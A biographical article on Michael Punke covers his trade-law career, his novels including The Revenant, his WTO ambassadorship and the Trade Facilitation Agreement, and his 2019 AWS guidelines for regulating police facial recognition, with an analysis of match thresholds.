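# Michael Punke: trade negotiator, novelist and public policy chief at Amazon Web Services

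## Trade law, government posts and books

Michael Punke is an American trade lawyer and novelist. He wrote *The Revenant*, the 2002 novel behind the film of the same name. He represented the United States at the World Trade Organization from 2010 to 2017, then joined Amazon Web Services that year as vice president for global public policy. That job brought him into AI policy from a background in negotiating trade rules. Amazon Web Services sells AI services, including software that compares faces, and in 2019 Punke signed a proposal for how governments should regulate facial recognition. He has no known signed statement on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) or on the risks of the most advanced models.

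The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the Geneva body in which member governments negotiate trade rules and settle trade disputes. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) is the American agency that negotiates trade agreements. One of its deputies also serves as ambassador to the WTO, and Punke held that post. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, rents out computing, storage and AI services.

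### Washington and Missoula, 1986–2009

Punke grew up in Torrington, Wyoming, finished high school early and began college at the University of Massachusetts before transferring to Washington, DC. He earned a BA in international relations there in 1986, according to George Washington University's alumni profile *Michael Punke*. At Cornell Law School he specialized in international legal affairs and was elected editor-in-chief of the *Cornell International Law Journal*. John Barcelo, who taught him at Cornell, remembered him as a leader and a very good writer in Maxim's *‘The Revenant’ Author Michael Punke Is the Most Successful Novelist*.

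In 1991 Punke took his first government job in trade, as international trade counsel to Max Baucus, a Democratic senator from Montana who then chaired the Senate Finance Committee's subcommittee on international trade. The full committee examines nominees for senior trade posts, and Baucus was chairing it when Punke appeared as a nominee in 2009. In the hearing record, *Nominations of Michael Punke, Islam Siddiqui, and Michael Mundaca* (2009), Baucus recalled that Punke had once sat on the senators' side of the dais.

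From 1993 to 1995 Punke worked in the Clinton White House as director for international economic affairs. He was appointed jointly to the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defense policy, and the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy. The White House's *President Obama Announces More Key Administration Posts* (2009) lists helping to manage the "interagency process" among his duties. In this process, departments with different interests, such as Agriculture and State in a dispute over farm exports, agree on a single American position before negotiators present it abroad.

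Mickey Kantor, then the US Trade Representative, hired Punke away in 1995. Punke was a senior policy adviser at USTR in 1995 and 1996, working on issues from agricultural trade to intellectual property protection. The WTO opened in January 1995 with new agreements on both subjects.

He then went into private practice. According to *Michael Punke*, a biography from the International Institute of Communications, a forum for regulators and companies, he worked in the international trade and regulatory group of the law firm Mayer Brown from 1998 to 2003. He was a partner for three of those years, so from about 2000. Lawyers in such groups typically advise companies on tariffs, import rules and trade disputes, but his official biographies name no clients.

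That leaves a gap between 1996 and 1998. Senator Jon Tester of Montana, urging colleagues to confirm Punke, credited him with 14 years of government service and private practice in Washington (Tester (2010), in *Nomination of Michael Punke*). If those years ended with the move to Montana in 2003, they began in 1989, and the dated posts fill only about ten of them. Most likely, he also practiced law before joining Baucus and again between USTR and Mayer Brown. This matters mainly because it bears on when and where he began his novel.

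In 2003 he left the firm and moved to Missoula, Montana. For the next six years he advised clients on trade through his own business, Michael Punke Consulting, taught as an adjunct professor at the University of Montana, and wrote. At his Senate nomination hearing in 2009, he told the committee that no professional experience had mattered more than watching what trade did to the people around him (Punke (2009), in *Statement of Michael Punke*). He had seen trainloads of Montana goods leave for overseas markets and had friends whose jobs depended on those exports. He had also watched lumber mills close. Punke had good reason to say this to a committee whose chairman was from Montana, but he had also lived there for six years.

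Ron Kirk, President Obama's first US Trade Representative, kept hearing Punke's name for the WTO job and was puzzled that someone with his résumé lived in Missoula. Kirk recalled telling him by phone, "You're either the perfect person for the job, or you're the Unabomber," according to a Washington Post profile that the Anchorage Daily News carried as *Meet the author of 'The Revenant'* (2015).

### Writing *The Revenant*

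Punke had wanted to write a political novel but gave it up. He told the Cowboy State Daily that he decided the story wasn't all that good (Jean, 2026, *The Untold Wyoming Story Behind The Oscar-Winning Movie, ‘The Revenant’*). Then, on a plane, he read a history of the fur trade and came across two short paragraphs about a trapper named Hugh Glass.

He wrote much of the book at his desk at Mayer Brown. He got up at about five, worked on the novel for two hours in the empty office, and put it away when colleagues arrived. At night he read and did research. He describes a "big push phase" of a year to a year and a half in which he barely slept, and says he caught pneumonia three times at the age of 36. Maxim, citing Punke's brother, reports three hours each morning and four bouts of pneumonia. Punke's own account is the better source on both points, though he gave it some 25 years later.

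Accounts of when he started writing are harder to reconcile. Maxim says that he began in 1997 and took four years, but his biography says he joined Mayer Brown in 1998, and the Post profile says he did the typing in the firm's Washington office. No published interview settles the matter, though the dates don't have to conflict. He was 51 in December 2015, so he was 36 in about 2001, which dates the exhausting last stretch at Mayer Brown, when he was already a partner. Four years earlier was 1997. He probably began before he joined the firm and did most of the early-morning work once he was there.

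Punke had little history to work with. In 1823 a grizzly bear mauled Glass during a trapping expedition in what is now South Dakota. Two men stayed behind to bury him when he died, but they took his rifle, knife and fire kit and left him alive. Glass dragged himself more than 200 miles, according to Maxim, to the nearest fort, got new equipment and went looking for them. When Glass caught up with one of them, John Fitzgerald, he told Fitzgerald he ought to kill him but settled for getting his rifle and belongings back.

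The bear attack, the desertion, the crawl and the final encounter come from the historical record. Punke calls these the "big mileposts" and says that everything else had to be filled in, so most of what happens and is said between them is his invention. He thinks the gaps would have made a nonfiction book about Glass difficult but made the story so good for a novel.

He tried to keep the invention plausible. He went to the archives, and he built lean-tos and set hunting traps near his home in Maryland to learn how they worked. He also drew on the summers he had worked, starting at 16, as a living-history guide at Fort Laramie, an old army post in Wyoming. There he wore an 1876 cavalry uniform, baked bread and fired an 1844 mountain howitzer twice a day. He told Jean that the scene in the novel where trappers fire a cannon comes from that job.

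Punke names the second deserter as Jim Bridger, later one of the most famous mountain men, and in interviews he treats this as history. Shmoop's *The Revenant*, a study guide without much authority, notes that the identification is disputed and that Punke sets out some of the evidence for it in the novel's afterword.

### A quiet publication and a loud film

Carroll & Graf, a now-defunct New York publisher, released the novel in 2002. Reviewers liked it, but few people bought it. Kantor, a friend and former boss of Punke's, told Maxim he was surprised it got so little attention. When senators praised Punke's books at his confirmation hearing seven years later, he thanked them and joked that if the whole panel read them, "I believe I could double my sales."

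The film rights had done better. Quartz's *The author behind “The Revenant” is an international trade expert and diplomat* dates their sale to 2001, before the book was published, while Jean places the option shortly after publication. The earlier date looks right, since the producer Akiva Goldsman acquired the unpublished manuscript in August 2001. The project then passed between directors and producers for a decade until Alejandro González Iñárritu took it on in 2011. Leonardo DiCaprio played Glass and Tom Hardy played Fitzgerald.

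Picador reissued the book in hardback in January 2015, and the film opened that December. According to the IIC biography, the novel later spent four weeks at number one on the *New York Times* bestseller list and has appeared in more than twenty languages. Very little of this success can have come from the original edition, since the Post's writer still treated large sales as only a possibility in December 2015.

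Punke calls the adaptation a beautiful film and says he is happy that it exists, but he is dissatisfied with its historical accuracy. In Iñárritu's film, Glass has a Pawnee son, whom the filmmakers made up, and kills Fitzgerald at the end, which the real Glass did not do. "Hollywood cares much less about historical accuracy," Punke told Jean. He raised his dissatisfaction again in a two-hour conversation with the hunter and writer Steven Rinella for MeatEater, where they discussed the argument that history is good enough that nobody needs to make things up. That argument fits Punke's description of his own method as a novelist, which is to invent only where the record is blank.

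### Royalties allowed, promotion barred

Punke was US ambassador to the WTO at the time, so he could not discuss the novel or give the Post an interview about it. He could keep the royalties, but his publicist, James Meader, complained to Maxim that Punke couldn't even sign copies.

The Anchorage Daily News text explains the ban, which covered even a little promotion, as a federal ethics rule against side work that might enrich an official and potentially abuse a high office. The split between royalties and publicity makes sense under the sort of rule that applies to presidential appointees. Open Casebook's *Regulation of the Conduct of Public Officials* reprints an executive order that bars full-time, noncareer appointees from earning money through outside work "performed during that Presidential appointment".

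Under that wording, the test is when the person does the work. Punke finished the novel years before he took office, so a royalty check in 2015 paid him for work he had done as a private lawyer. A bookshop signing or a magazine interview in 2015 would have been new work done while he was ambassador, and it would have paid him through extra sales. Neither profile cites this order, so linking it to his case is an inference, but it matches the restriction he had to observe. Maxim attributes the ban to the State Department, which is probably loose wording, since USTR belongs to the Executive Office of the President.

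Quartz reported that the rule allowed him to attend an awards ceremony as long as he gave no interviews on the red carpet. He missed the film's Los Angeles premiere because he was in Nairobi for WTO negotiations.

### *Fire and Brimstone*, *Last Stand* and *Ridgeline*

Between the novel's first publication and the move to Geneva, Punke wrote two books of history. *Fire and Brimstone* (2006) is about the 1917 North Butte mining disaster in Butte, Montana. Some accounts of his career date it to 2013, but the first edition must be earlier, because the White House announcement of September 2009 credits him with two nonfiction books and Baucus discussed this one by name at the hearing that November. Baucus described it as a story of people facing adversity and a community that holds together. It was a finalist for the Mountains and Plains Booksellers Award, according to Open Road Media's *Michael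 Punke*.

*Last Stand* (2007) follows George Bird Grinnell, who edited the magazine *Forest and Stream* and campaigned to save the American buffalo. Grinnell dug for dinosaur bones in the West as a young man, and Punke told Distinctly Montana he thinks this let Grinnell imagine that a species could vanish completely, which many of his contemporaries could not. Grinnell learned an ethic of "self-denial" from his mentor Lucy Audubon, who meant that one generation should not consume everything and should look after what it has for the next. He applied it by campaigning for hunting seasons and limits on how much game a hunter could take.

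The book also covers Yellowstone's early years, when Congress gave the park no budget for a long time and rangers had no power to arrest or fine poachers. For his research, Punke hiked up the Pelican Creek valley to see where the poacher Edgar Howell slaughtered buffalo, and he read original documents in the park's archives. He also gives his own opinions in the book, calling Audubon's idea the foundation of environmentalism today and saying it is hard not to be dispirited about climate change. Senator Mike Enzi of Wyoming told the Senate Finance Committee that he was partway through the book and enjoying it.

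Punke's second novel, *Ridgeline*, came out in June 2021 and is about the Fetterman Fight of December 21, 1866, in which Lakota warriors and their allies destroyed a US Army force in Wyoming's Powder River country. According to the summary in Montana Living's *Great Montana reads from Montana Authors*, Colonel Henry Carrington had arrived that year to protect a new road for gold miners and settlers and meant to build a fort in the middle of Lakota hunting grounds. The Lakota leader Red Cloud works to form an alliance of tribes. The young Crazy Horse harasses the soldiers through the autumn, and in the final battle he acts as the decoy who draws them into a trap.

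Punke tells the story from both sides. The characters on the army's side include several soldiers, an aging Jim Bridger and the reckless Lieutenant Grummond's young wife, who keeps a secret journal. Michael Shay, reviewing the novel for WyoFile, highlighted its attention to tactics. The Lakota cannot meet cannon and repeating rifles head-on, so their leaders have to devise a kind of guerrilla war, and an overeager young warrior ruins one of their ambushes. Shay found the book balanced and empathetic. Kirkus Reviews (2021) called it "nuanced", and Publishers Weekly, in a notice reprinted by the Iowa City Public Library, called it historical fiction at its best. It won the 2022 Spur Award for best western historical novel and a 2021 Langum prize, according to the publisher's listing on NetGalley.

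The novel is more reliable as history for some characters than for others. Many writers have portrayed Captain William Fetterman, who led the soldiers to their deaths, as a fool. Punke makes him capable and level-headed. He told Distinctly Montana that the best evidence supported this portrayal, and he lists his nonfiction sources at the end of the book. A review excerpted on Book Marks cites the novelist Larry McMurtry's remark that there are fewer verifiable facts about Crazy Horse than about Alexander the Great. Punke has Crazy Horse devise the whole strategy, which must be largely guesswork.

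People have looked for links between Punke's novels and his work as a trade negotiator. Baucus told his committee that *The Revenant* was about "a fellow who did not let anybody take advantage of him", and that the country would need some of that in Geneva. The hearing was friendly, and the remark got a laugh. Punke's remarks about the novels concern history and landscape ("the land itself is a character in every Western story"), and he has not presented either book as a comment on trade or government.

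In March 2026, he told Jean that he was working on two screenplays. One is a contemporary western set in Montana, and the other is an adaptation of *Ridgeline*, which is under option for a film.

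## US ambassador to the World Trade Organization, 2010–2017

### Two hearings and a recess appointment

President Obama announced on September 3, 2009 that he would nominate Punke. US Trade Representative Ron Kirk, who was in New Delhi that day for a meeting of 36 trade ministers, asked the Senate to confirm Punke quickly, according to USTR's *United States Trade Representative Ron Kirk Welcomes Nomination of Michael Punke* (2009). The previous ambassador, Peter Allgeier, had just left, and the deputy chief of the Geneva mission was filling in.

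The Senate took more than two years to confirm Punke. Its Finance Committee questioned him on November 4 and approved him 23–0 in December. Then Jim Bunning, a Kentucky Republican who had voted for him in committee, put a hold on the nomination, an objection by a single senator that can delay a full Senate vote for months. Bunning wanted Kirk to file a complaint about Canada's ban on flavored cigarettes and had no objection to Punke himself. Canada had introduced the ban to discourage teenagers from smoking, but the tobacco industry feared that it would also cover American-blend cigarettes. Most of this account comes from Democrats who were attacking Bunning on the Senate floor, in the Congressional Record's *Executive Nominations* (2010), but Reuters' *US Republican Bunning stirs anger with WTO block* gives the same motive. One of those Democrats, Sheldon Whitehouse, pointed out that Bunning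 was blocking the officials who would negotiate with Canada over such a dispute.

Tester told the Senate that trading partners were using the empty post as an excuse to stall. That may have been true to a small extent, but the talks had made little progress since a failed meeting in July 2008, as Zengerle and Palmer (2009) reported in *Obama Picks Punke to Be U.S. Ambassador to WTO* on the day of the announcement. Punke had also been working for USTR as a consultant since January 2010, so he was not entirely absent.

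Obama bypassed the hold in March 2010 with a recess appointment, which lets a president fill a post temporarily without a vote while the Senate is away. The White House's *President Obama Announces Recess Appointments to Key Administration Positions* lists Punke among 15 appointees, whose nominations would remain before the Senate. Kirk welcomed him to the job on March 27, and Punke was to move to Geneva immediately (USTR (2010)).

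A recess appointment lasts until the end of the Senate's next session. One made during a session can therefore run up to a year longer than one made between sessions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recess Appointments Made by President Barack Obama*. Punke's ran to December 2011. He returned to the Finance Committee that September, after Bunning had retired, and the Senate confirmed him on October 20, as USTR's *Deputy U.S. Trade Representative Punke, Chief Agricultural Negotiator Siddiqui Confirmed* (2011) announced the next day. Accounts that date his term from 2011 are based on the confirmation, but by then he had been doing the job for almost 19 months. He still held the post on January 11, 2017, when he was due to give a retrospective talk on US trade policy, according to the World Affairs Council's *U.S. Trade Policies and Priorities* (2017).

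### Consensus and the Doha Round

Punke told the committee at the first hearing that "no deal is better than a bad deal" in the Doha Round, the WTO negotiations that opened in 2001 to cut trade barriers across many sectors at once. He said he had heard this from senators, their staffs and interest groups, but he also said he thought a good deal was doable.

The WTO, which had 153 members in 2009, works by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no member at the meeting formally objects. Agreement was even harder in the Doha round because members had chosen to treat it as a "single undertaking", in which no part is final until every part is agreed. A country unhappy about cotton could hold up an agreement on banking. Punke made a similar complaint in *Questions for Mr. Michael Punke* (2009), his written answers to senators, saying that Brazil and others were holding services hostage to a breakthrough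 on farm and industrial goods.

Many governments wanted the United States to accept the terms under discussion in July 2008. Punke called them unacceptable because they would do little to open China, Brazil, India and other fast-growing markets to American exporters. He wanted to continue the full talks but also to bargain one-on-one with the larger emerging economies, so that each would have to say exactly what it would give up. He still defended consensus as being in the American interest, which makes sense because it also let the United States veto deals like the 2008 one.

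Punke had made little progress after eighteen months in Geneva. "After ten years, we're deadlocked," he told the committee in *Statement by Ambassador Michael Punke* (2011). He said that China, Brazil and India had grown enormously since 2001 but had so far refused to take on matching responsibilities. Some foreign leaders thought the United States had failed to lead. Punke replied at the same hearing that American negotiators had been creative and flexible, and that he "could not be more confident and proud of the U.S. role", according to The Hagstrom Report's *Baucus urges confirmation vote on trade appointees*.

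Chakravarthi Raghavan (2014), a longtime trade journalist writing for the advocacy group Third World Network, put most of the blame on the United States and other developed countries. He argued in *Misplaced claims of deadline sanctity for TFA* that the round had missed most of its deadlines because they withheld consensus. He said that every member except the United States would accept the 2008 draft on agriculture, or at least work from it. It's hard to say who was more to blame, but the two accounts are fairly compatible. Washington refused the 2008 terms because it wanted more from the emerging economies, which thought they had already offered enough.

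Members finally acknowledged the impasse in December 2011, which Punke treated as good news. In *Testimony of Ambassador Michael Punke* (2012), he told a House committee that the WTO couldn't fix its problems without first admitting them, and that there was "a marked new energy in Geneva". Negotiators could now take one subject out of the round and try to get all members to agree on it, as they did with customs procedures, or gather a smaller group of willing countries, as they did with technology tariffs.

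### The Trade Facilitation Agreement

The Trade Facilitation Agreement covers the handling of goods at the border. Customs offices give priority to perishable goods and can release a shipment before the duty on it is settled. Governments also accept electronic payment and limit the fees they charge on imports and exports (Financial Tribune). The agreement also covers advance rulings, which let an importer find out how customs will classify a product before shipping it. Developing countries were wary of the cost, and for the first time in a WTO agreement they could set their own schedules for putting the rules into effect.

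Ministers approved the text in Bali on December 7, 2013, as part of a package that also dealt with food reserves. India buys grain from farmers at official prices and stores it for the poor. Under WTO rules, such purchases can count toward a limit on farm subsidies. In Bali, members agreed on a "peace clause", a promise not to bring legal challenges against certain existing programs of this kind, and said they would try to find a permanent solution by the end of 2017.

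The remaining formal step was for the WTO's General Council, on which all members sit, to adopt a protocol by July 31, 2014, adding the customs agreement to the WTO's treaties. This again required consensus, and India refused to join it. According to a briefing from the Parliament of India (2014), India refused because developed countries had focused only on customs since Bali and neglected everything else, above all food reserves.

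Punke answered at the General Council on July 25 that the issue was whether members would keep their commitments (*Statement by Ambassador Michael Punke at the World Trade Organization General Council*, 2014). He pointed out that everyone had agreed to take until 2017 to work on food reserves. He said the United States had submitted a paper on the subject in March, while the countries complaining about slow progress had made their first proposal nine days before the meeting. He also said the Bali deal had turned the lights back on at the WTO and a handful of members were about to turn them off again.

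Other members shared India's concerns. South Africa told the same meeting that repeatedly failing to deliver for the poorest members could equally harm the WTO's credibility. A diplomat told Third World Network that the African, least-developed and African, Caribbean and Pacific groups had all restated the principle of the single undertaking. Several governments wanted the protocol to say that the customs agreement would take effect only when the whole round was finished.

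Raghavan replied to Punke mostly by listing commitments that WTO members had not met on time. Ministers had promised to finish the Doha Round by January 2005 and then in 2006. Rich countries were supposed to end their export subsidies for cotton in 2006, and all members were to end farm export subsidies by 2013. He also named two disputes, over online gambling and clove cigarettes, in which the United States had not complied with WTO rulings against it. This was awkward for Punke, who had told senators in 2011 that WTO rules "have teeth".

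The list shows that missing a deadline was normal at the WTO and that Washington treated only some promises as binding. But it doesn't show that India was entitled to reopen a bargain it had accepted seven months earlier. Punke also had a consistency problem. When senators asked him in 2009 about settling cotton subsidies ahead of the rest of the round, he said this was not in the American interest because the whole package needed a delicate balance of concessions. Developing countries were now saying much the same about customs. The main difference is that all members had agreed in Bali to settle customs first, which they had never done for cotton.

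The deadline passed, and the deadlock lasted four months. The United States and India then worked out a compromise, and the General Council adopted three decisions on November 27. According to USTR's *Statement by Ambassador Froman Welcoming WTO Decisions Regarding the Trade Facilitation Agreement* (2014), members adopted the customs protocol, gave themselves until July 2015 to plan the rest of the Doha work, and made clear that the peace clause would continue until they adopted a permanent solution. Michael Froman, who had succeeded Kirk, said the compromise preserved the letter and spirit of Bali. India's commerce minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, told Parliament that it vindicated India's stand (The Hindu).

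Sitharaman had the better case. India got protection that could not lapse while the talks continued, which mattered because ministers failed to agree on a permanent solution in 2017. The United States got the customs agreement it wanted, with no condition tying it to the rest of the round, and gave up little in return.

Two-thirds of the members then had to ratify the agreement. Ratifications by Rwanda, Oman, Chad and Jordan passed the threshold of 110, and it came into force on February 22, 2017, a month after the Obama administration ended. The WTO's *Trade facilitation* (2017) calls it the first multilateral deal concluded in the organization's 21 years. Tonga's ratification in January 2026 brought the total to 162 of 166 members, and members have committed to putting 87.4% of the provisions into effect, according to Freight News' *Members advance work on 2026 review of Trade Facilitation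 Agreement* (2026).

WTO economists forecast in 2015 that full implementation of the Trade Facilitation Agreement would cut trade costs by an average of 14.3% and the time needed to import goods by more than a day and a half (ICSF). The measured effect so far is much smaller. eTrade for all, a development partnership, puts the cut in trade costs at 1 to 4% and the gain in trade at more than $230 billion. *Trade and Welfare Effects of the WTO Trade Facilitation Agreement* (Beverelli, Gourevich and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the agreement raised world trade by 1.17%, about half of what the 2015 forecast implied, although other economists had predicted as little as 0.2%. Trade in farm goods rose by 5%, and developing countries that had made commitments gained the most. The comparison with 2015 is a little unfair, because that forecast assumed every country would apply every rule, and the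 2023 estimate covers only about the first three years.

### Tariffs on technology

Participants in the 1996 Information Technology Agreement dropped their tariffs on computers, telephone equipment, most semiconductors and similar goods. They did not update the list of products as the industry changed, so newer kinds of chips and devices could still face duties. Preparations to expand the agreement were under way when Punke testified in 2012, and participants completed the expansion at the WTO's ministerial meeting in Nairobi in December 2015.

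About fifty members took part in the deal, which did not require a consensus of the whole WTO. In his 2009 answers, Punke had called this the "critical mass" approach. If the countries doing 90% of the world's trade in a product agree to drop their tariffs on it, the cuts also apply to exports from members that promised nothing, because WTO rules generally require a member to charge all other members the same tariff. These outsiders benefit without cutting their own tariffs, but they do so little of the trade that the participants can accept this. If a major exporter stays out, the others have much less reason to sign.

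The expansion covered 201 products with annual trade of about $1.3 trillion, including newer types of integrated circuits, chipmaking equipment, satellite navigation equipment and medical scanners. Manufacturers of computing hardware move parts across several borders before a product is finished, and a tariff at each crossing raises the cost. The expansion mattered more for new components and chipmaking equipment than for data center servers, because ordinary computers and most older chips were already free of duty among the participants.

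Punke's IIC biography claims too much when it says that he "led" the negotiations that produced both agreements. He led the US side, as the senior American official in Geneva throughout, and made the American case in person in speeches in 2014. Other people ran the talks. The Philippine Mission to the WTO's *Philippine ambassador presides over crucial WTO meeting* (2014) names Esteban Conejos as chairman of the committee that approved the customs protocol. The WTO's director-general, Roberto Azevêdo, circulated the three draft decisions that ended the deadlock, and the newsletter Geneva Watch (2014) traces the accord to the understanding between the United States and India. Froman did not name Punke when he welcomed it. The European Union's ambassador chaired the technology talks, and the Americans' main contribution was a bargain with China over the product list in November 2014. The biography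 also refers to a "2015 Information Technology Agreement", but the 2015 deal expanded an existing agreement.

### Talks that did not finish

According to the same biography, Punke had lead responsibility for three other negotiations. None of them produced an agreement.

Punke did more to explain the services talks in public than any others. By 2012 he had concluded that the major players were too entrenched for the WTO to make real progress on services any time soon. The alternative came from a group called the Really Good Friends of Services, a name he admitted was bad. It had grown from 16 participants to 20 in six months. More than a hundred trade agreements already covered services, and the group planned to combine their best provisions in one new agreement, later called the Trade in Services Agreement. The United States had free trade agreements with only ten of the participants, so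 it stood to gain access to large markets such as Japan and the European Union.

Brazil, China and India were not in the group. Their absence made the talks easier, but Punke had spent three years trying to open their markets. The agreement's benefits would go only to participants, at least at first, unlike those of the technology tariff cuts. Punke hoped that the agreement would be a "stepping stone" back to the full WTO, with high standards that other countries would later adopt.

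He told the House committee that people were using the internet 500 times as much as when the Doha Round began, and that trade rules had not caught up with government policies on "data flows and storage". American negotiators later proposed that participants should not block companies from moving data across borders or make them store it locally. He would later defend a version of this position at AWS. The European Union was reluctant to accept such a rule without strong protection for its privacy laws, and the question was still open when the talks stopped at the end of 2016. The Trump administration did not resume them. In October 2023, under President Biden, the United States withdrew its support for similar data rules in the WTO's talks on electronic commerce.

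The United States and the European Union began talks in 2013 on a broad agreement, the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership. Tariffs between them were already fairly low, so much of the argument was over regulation, food standards, government contracts and whether foreign investors could sue governments in special tribunals. Protests in Europe, especially in Germany, made concessions harder. The two sides had not settled these questions when Donald Trump won the 2016 election, and the talks stopped. In 2019 the EU's member governments declared their negotiating instructions obsolete. Dan Mullaney, an assistant US Trade Representative, was the chief US negotiator, so Punke's "lead responsibility" for the talks probably means that he supervised the work.

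The Environmental Goods Agreement came closest to the model that had worked for technology. In 2014, a group of members including the United States, China and the European Union began talks on dropping tariffs on products such as solar panels and wind turbines. They planned to extend the cuts to all WTO members. They had not agreed on a definition of an environmental good, so each participant could push to include products it exported and exclude those it wanted to protect. Ministers met in Geneva in December 2016 to finish the list of products but failed, partly because China and the European Union could not agree about bicycles.

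## His 2019 proposal for regulating facial recognition

Amazon announced Rekognition, its image-analysis service, in 2016, the year before Punke joined AWS. Police began to use one of its features, which compares a face with a stored collection of faces and reports likely matches. Courthouse News (2020) reported, for example, that the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon compared faces from surveillance cameras with its past mugshots. In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) made public that Amazon was selling the service to police. Punke responded to the dispute that followed in a blog post on February 7, 2019, his main signed statement on AI.

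### Two tests and Amazon's replies

An ACLU-led coalition wrote to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, asking the company to stop providing face surveillance to governments. Nearly 70 civil rights groups had joined by July 2018. The ACLU (2021) put the 2018 total at nearly 100 organizations, probably because more joined later. Matt Wood, general manager of AI at AWS, answered the early criticism in AWS's *Some quick thoughts on the public discussion regarding facial recognition*. He wrote that nobody had reported police abuse of Rekognition and that it would be wrong to ban a promising technology because bad actors might use it. Punke repeated both points in 2019.

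The ACLU then ran its own test. According to its lawyer Jacob Snow, the ACLU loaded 25,000 public arrest photos into Rekognition and searched them for every member of Congress, using the default settings (Snow (2018), in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). The software wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested. The test cost $12.33. The ACLU of Northern California's *Amazon Facial Surveillance Technology Falsely Identifies 28 Members of Congress* said that an independent expert verified the results and that the test mirrored how the Oregon sheriff used the product.

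Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of color, who made up 20% of Congress. That is about 11 people, when a proportional share would be five or six, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. But the gap doesn't prove that the software was worse at telling people of color apart. If they were overrepresented in the arrest photos, members of color would have had more lookalikes to be confused with.

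Amazon objected to the use of the default setting, which reported any match scoring 80% or more. An AWS spokesperson said the company advised police to use at least 95%, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). Wood then gave the figure as 99%. Amazon ran a similar test at 99%, with more than 30 times as many faces, and it misidentified no members of Congress (Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology*).

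The second test came out in January 2019. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested software from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, which Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, had tested earlier, and added products from Amazon and a smaller firm, Kairos. They gave each product photos of African and European members of parliament and checked whether it correctly classified each person as male or female. Rekognition was wrong for 8.66% of faces overall and for 31.37% of darker-skinned women. Its error rate for lighter-skinned men was zero, according to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition*. Random guessing would be wrong about half the time. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii had all greatly reduced their errors on darker-skinned women since the first audit, so the problem was at least partly fixable.

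Wood replied in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He said the researchers had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, and that police used facial recognition, a separate feature built on different technology. He also said they had used an outdated version. AWS had run the new version on more than 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy.

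### The five guidelines

Punke signed AWS's *Some Thoughts on Facial Recognition Legislation* about two weeks after the audit. He said AWS had spent months talking to customers, researchers and policymakers, and he asked lawmakers in the United States and elsewhere to consider five guidelines.

The first was that facial recognition must comply with existing law, including the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. Customers are responsible for complying. AWS's role is to enforce its acceptable use policy, which forbids illegal uses, by cutting off customers who violate it. Where it is unclear how an older law applies, legislators would have to clarify it, and Punke offered AWS's help.

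Punke next proposed a duty of human review for police. Officers should check a match themselves before deciding to interview or detain anyone, and they should have other compelling evidence. He exempted uses such as unlocking a phone or letting an employee into an office, arguing that these don't affect civil rights. This is mostly right for phones, but an employee wrongly locked out of a workplace would also want a person to check.

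In his third guideline, Punke recommended a 99% confidence threshold when police use the software to identify people, or when a use could threaten civil liberties. Again, police would have to apply it. AWS could have stopped returning matches below that threshold to its police customers, but Punke didn't propose that.

Punke also encouraged police agencies to publish regular reports on whether and how they use facial recognition and what safeguards they have. AWS would help decide what the reports should contain. He did not ask for error rates or the number of people wrongly stopped, the figures an outsider would most need.

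Finally, he called for visible written notices wherever video surveillance and facial recognition are used together in public or commercial premises. Whoever runs the premises, such as a shopping center or restaurant, would be responsible for the notices. Legislators would have to decide whether existing state laws on video cameras were adequate. A notice requirement is much weaker than a consent requirement, since a shopper who objects to the cameras can only leave.

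Punke also supported independent testing, which GeekWire counted as a sixth recommendation. He wanted bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests facial recognition software, to develop standards and benchmarks. AWS would provide assistance and research grants. Wood had said in January that NIST could not download Rekognition and test it like other products because it runs only on Amazon's own systems. Punke supported new tests for cloud software but set no date for AWS to submit to one.

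He also backed a national law to protect civil rights and make governments open about their use of the technology. At the time, Washington State legislators were considering rules for companies that developed facial recognition, and a San Francisco official had proposed a ban. A national law would suit a company that sells the same service in every state, especially if it replaced stricter local rules. Punke did not ask Congress to override those rules, however.

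These proposals place most of the duties on the police and other customers, and very few on the vendor. That is a fairly natural position for a vendor to take, and police do make the decisions that can put someone in jail. But AWS wrote the default settings and was better placed than a small sheriff's office to know how often the software failed.

### What a 99% threshold does

Rekognition turns each face into a list of numbers and gives each pair of faces a score from 0 to 100, which AWS now calls a similarity score. The customer picks the threshold, the lowest score to accept as a possible match.

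Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones, because two photos of the same person can score poorly if the light, angle or expression differs. The best setting depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* suggests that 80% may be fine for a personal photo collection, where a few wrong matches do little harm. Punke had good reason to favor a higher threshold for police, who lose a lead when they miss a match but may arrest an innocent person if they act on a false one.

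The Congress test shows why even a very accurate system makes mistakes in a large search. Checking up to 535 members' faces against 25,000 photos takes up to about 13.4 million comparisons. If each of the 28 misidentified members had one false match, the software was wrong only about once in every 480,000 comparisons, but it still wrongly linked about one member in 19 to an arrest photo.

AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, which describes the version current in October 2024, gives test results from iBeta, an outside laboratory. With good photos and a threshold of 95, the software correctly rejected at least 99.99988% of pairs of different people in every demographic group tested, which means it wrongly matched about 1.2 pairs per million in the worst group. At that rate, a search the size of the Congress test would still produce about 16 false matches. The software would probably do worse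 with blurry surveillance images.

A 99% score also does not mean a 99% chance that the police have the right person. Suppose a department runs 100 searches against 500,000 mugshots, and the software makes 1.2 false matches per million comparisons, or about 60 in total. If the real suspect is in the database in 30 of the searches and the software finds all 30, only a third of the matches are correct. A higher threshold would improve that share, but the share would still depend on the size of the database and how often the suspect is in it. If the person being searched for is never in the database, as was presumably the case in the Congress test, every match is wrong, whatever its score.

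Something similar happened in Britain, where 91% of the facial identifications by South Wales Police between May 2017 and March 2018 were false, according to figures Buolamwini gave Congress in written testimony (Buolamwini (2019), in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*). The force used a different company's software.

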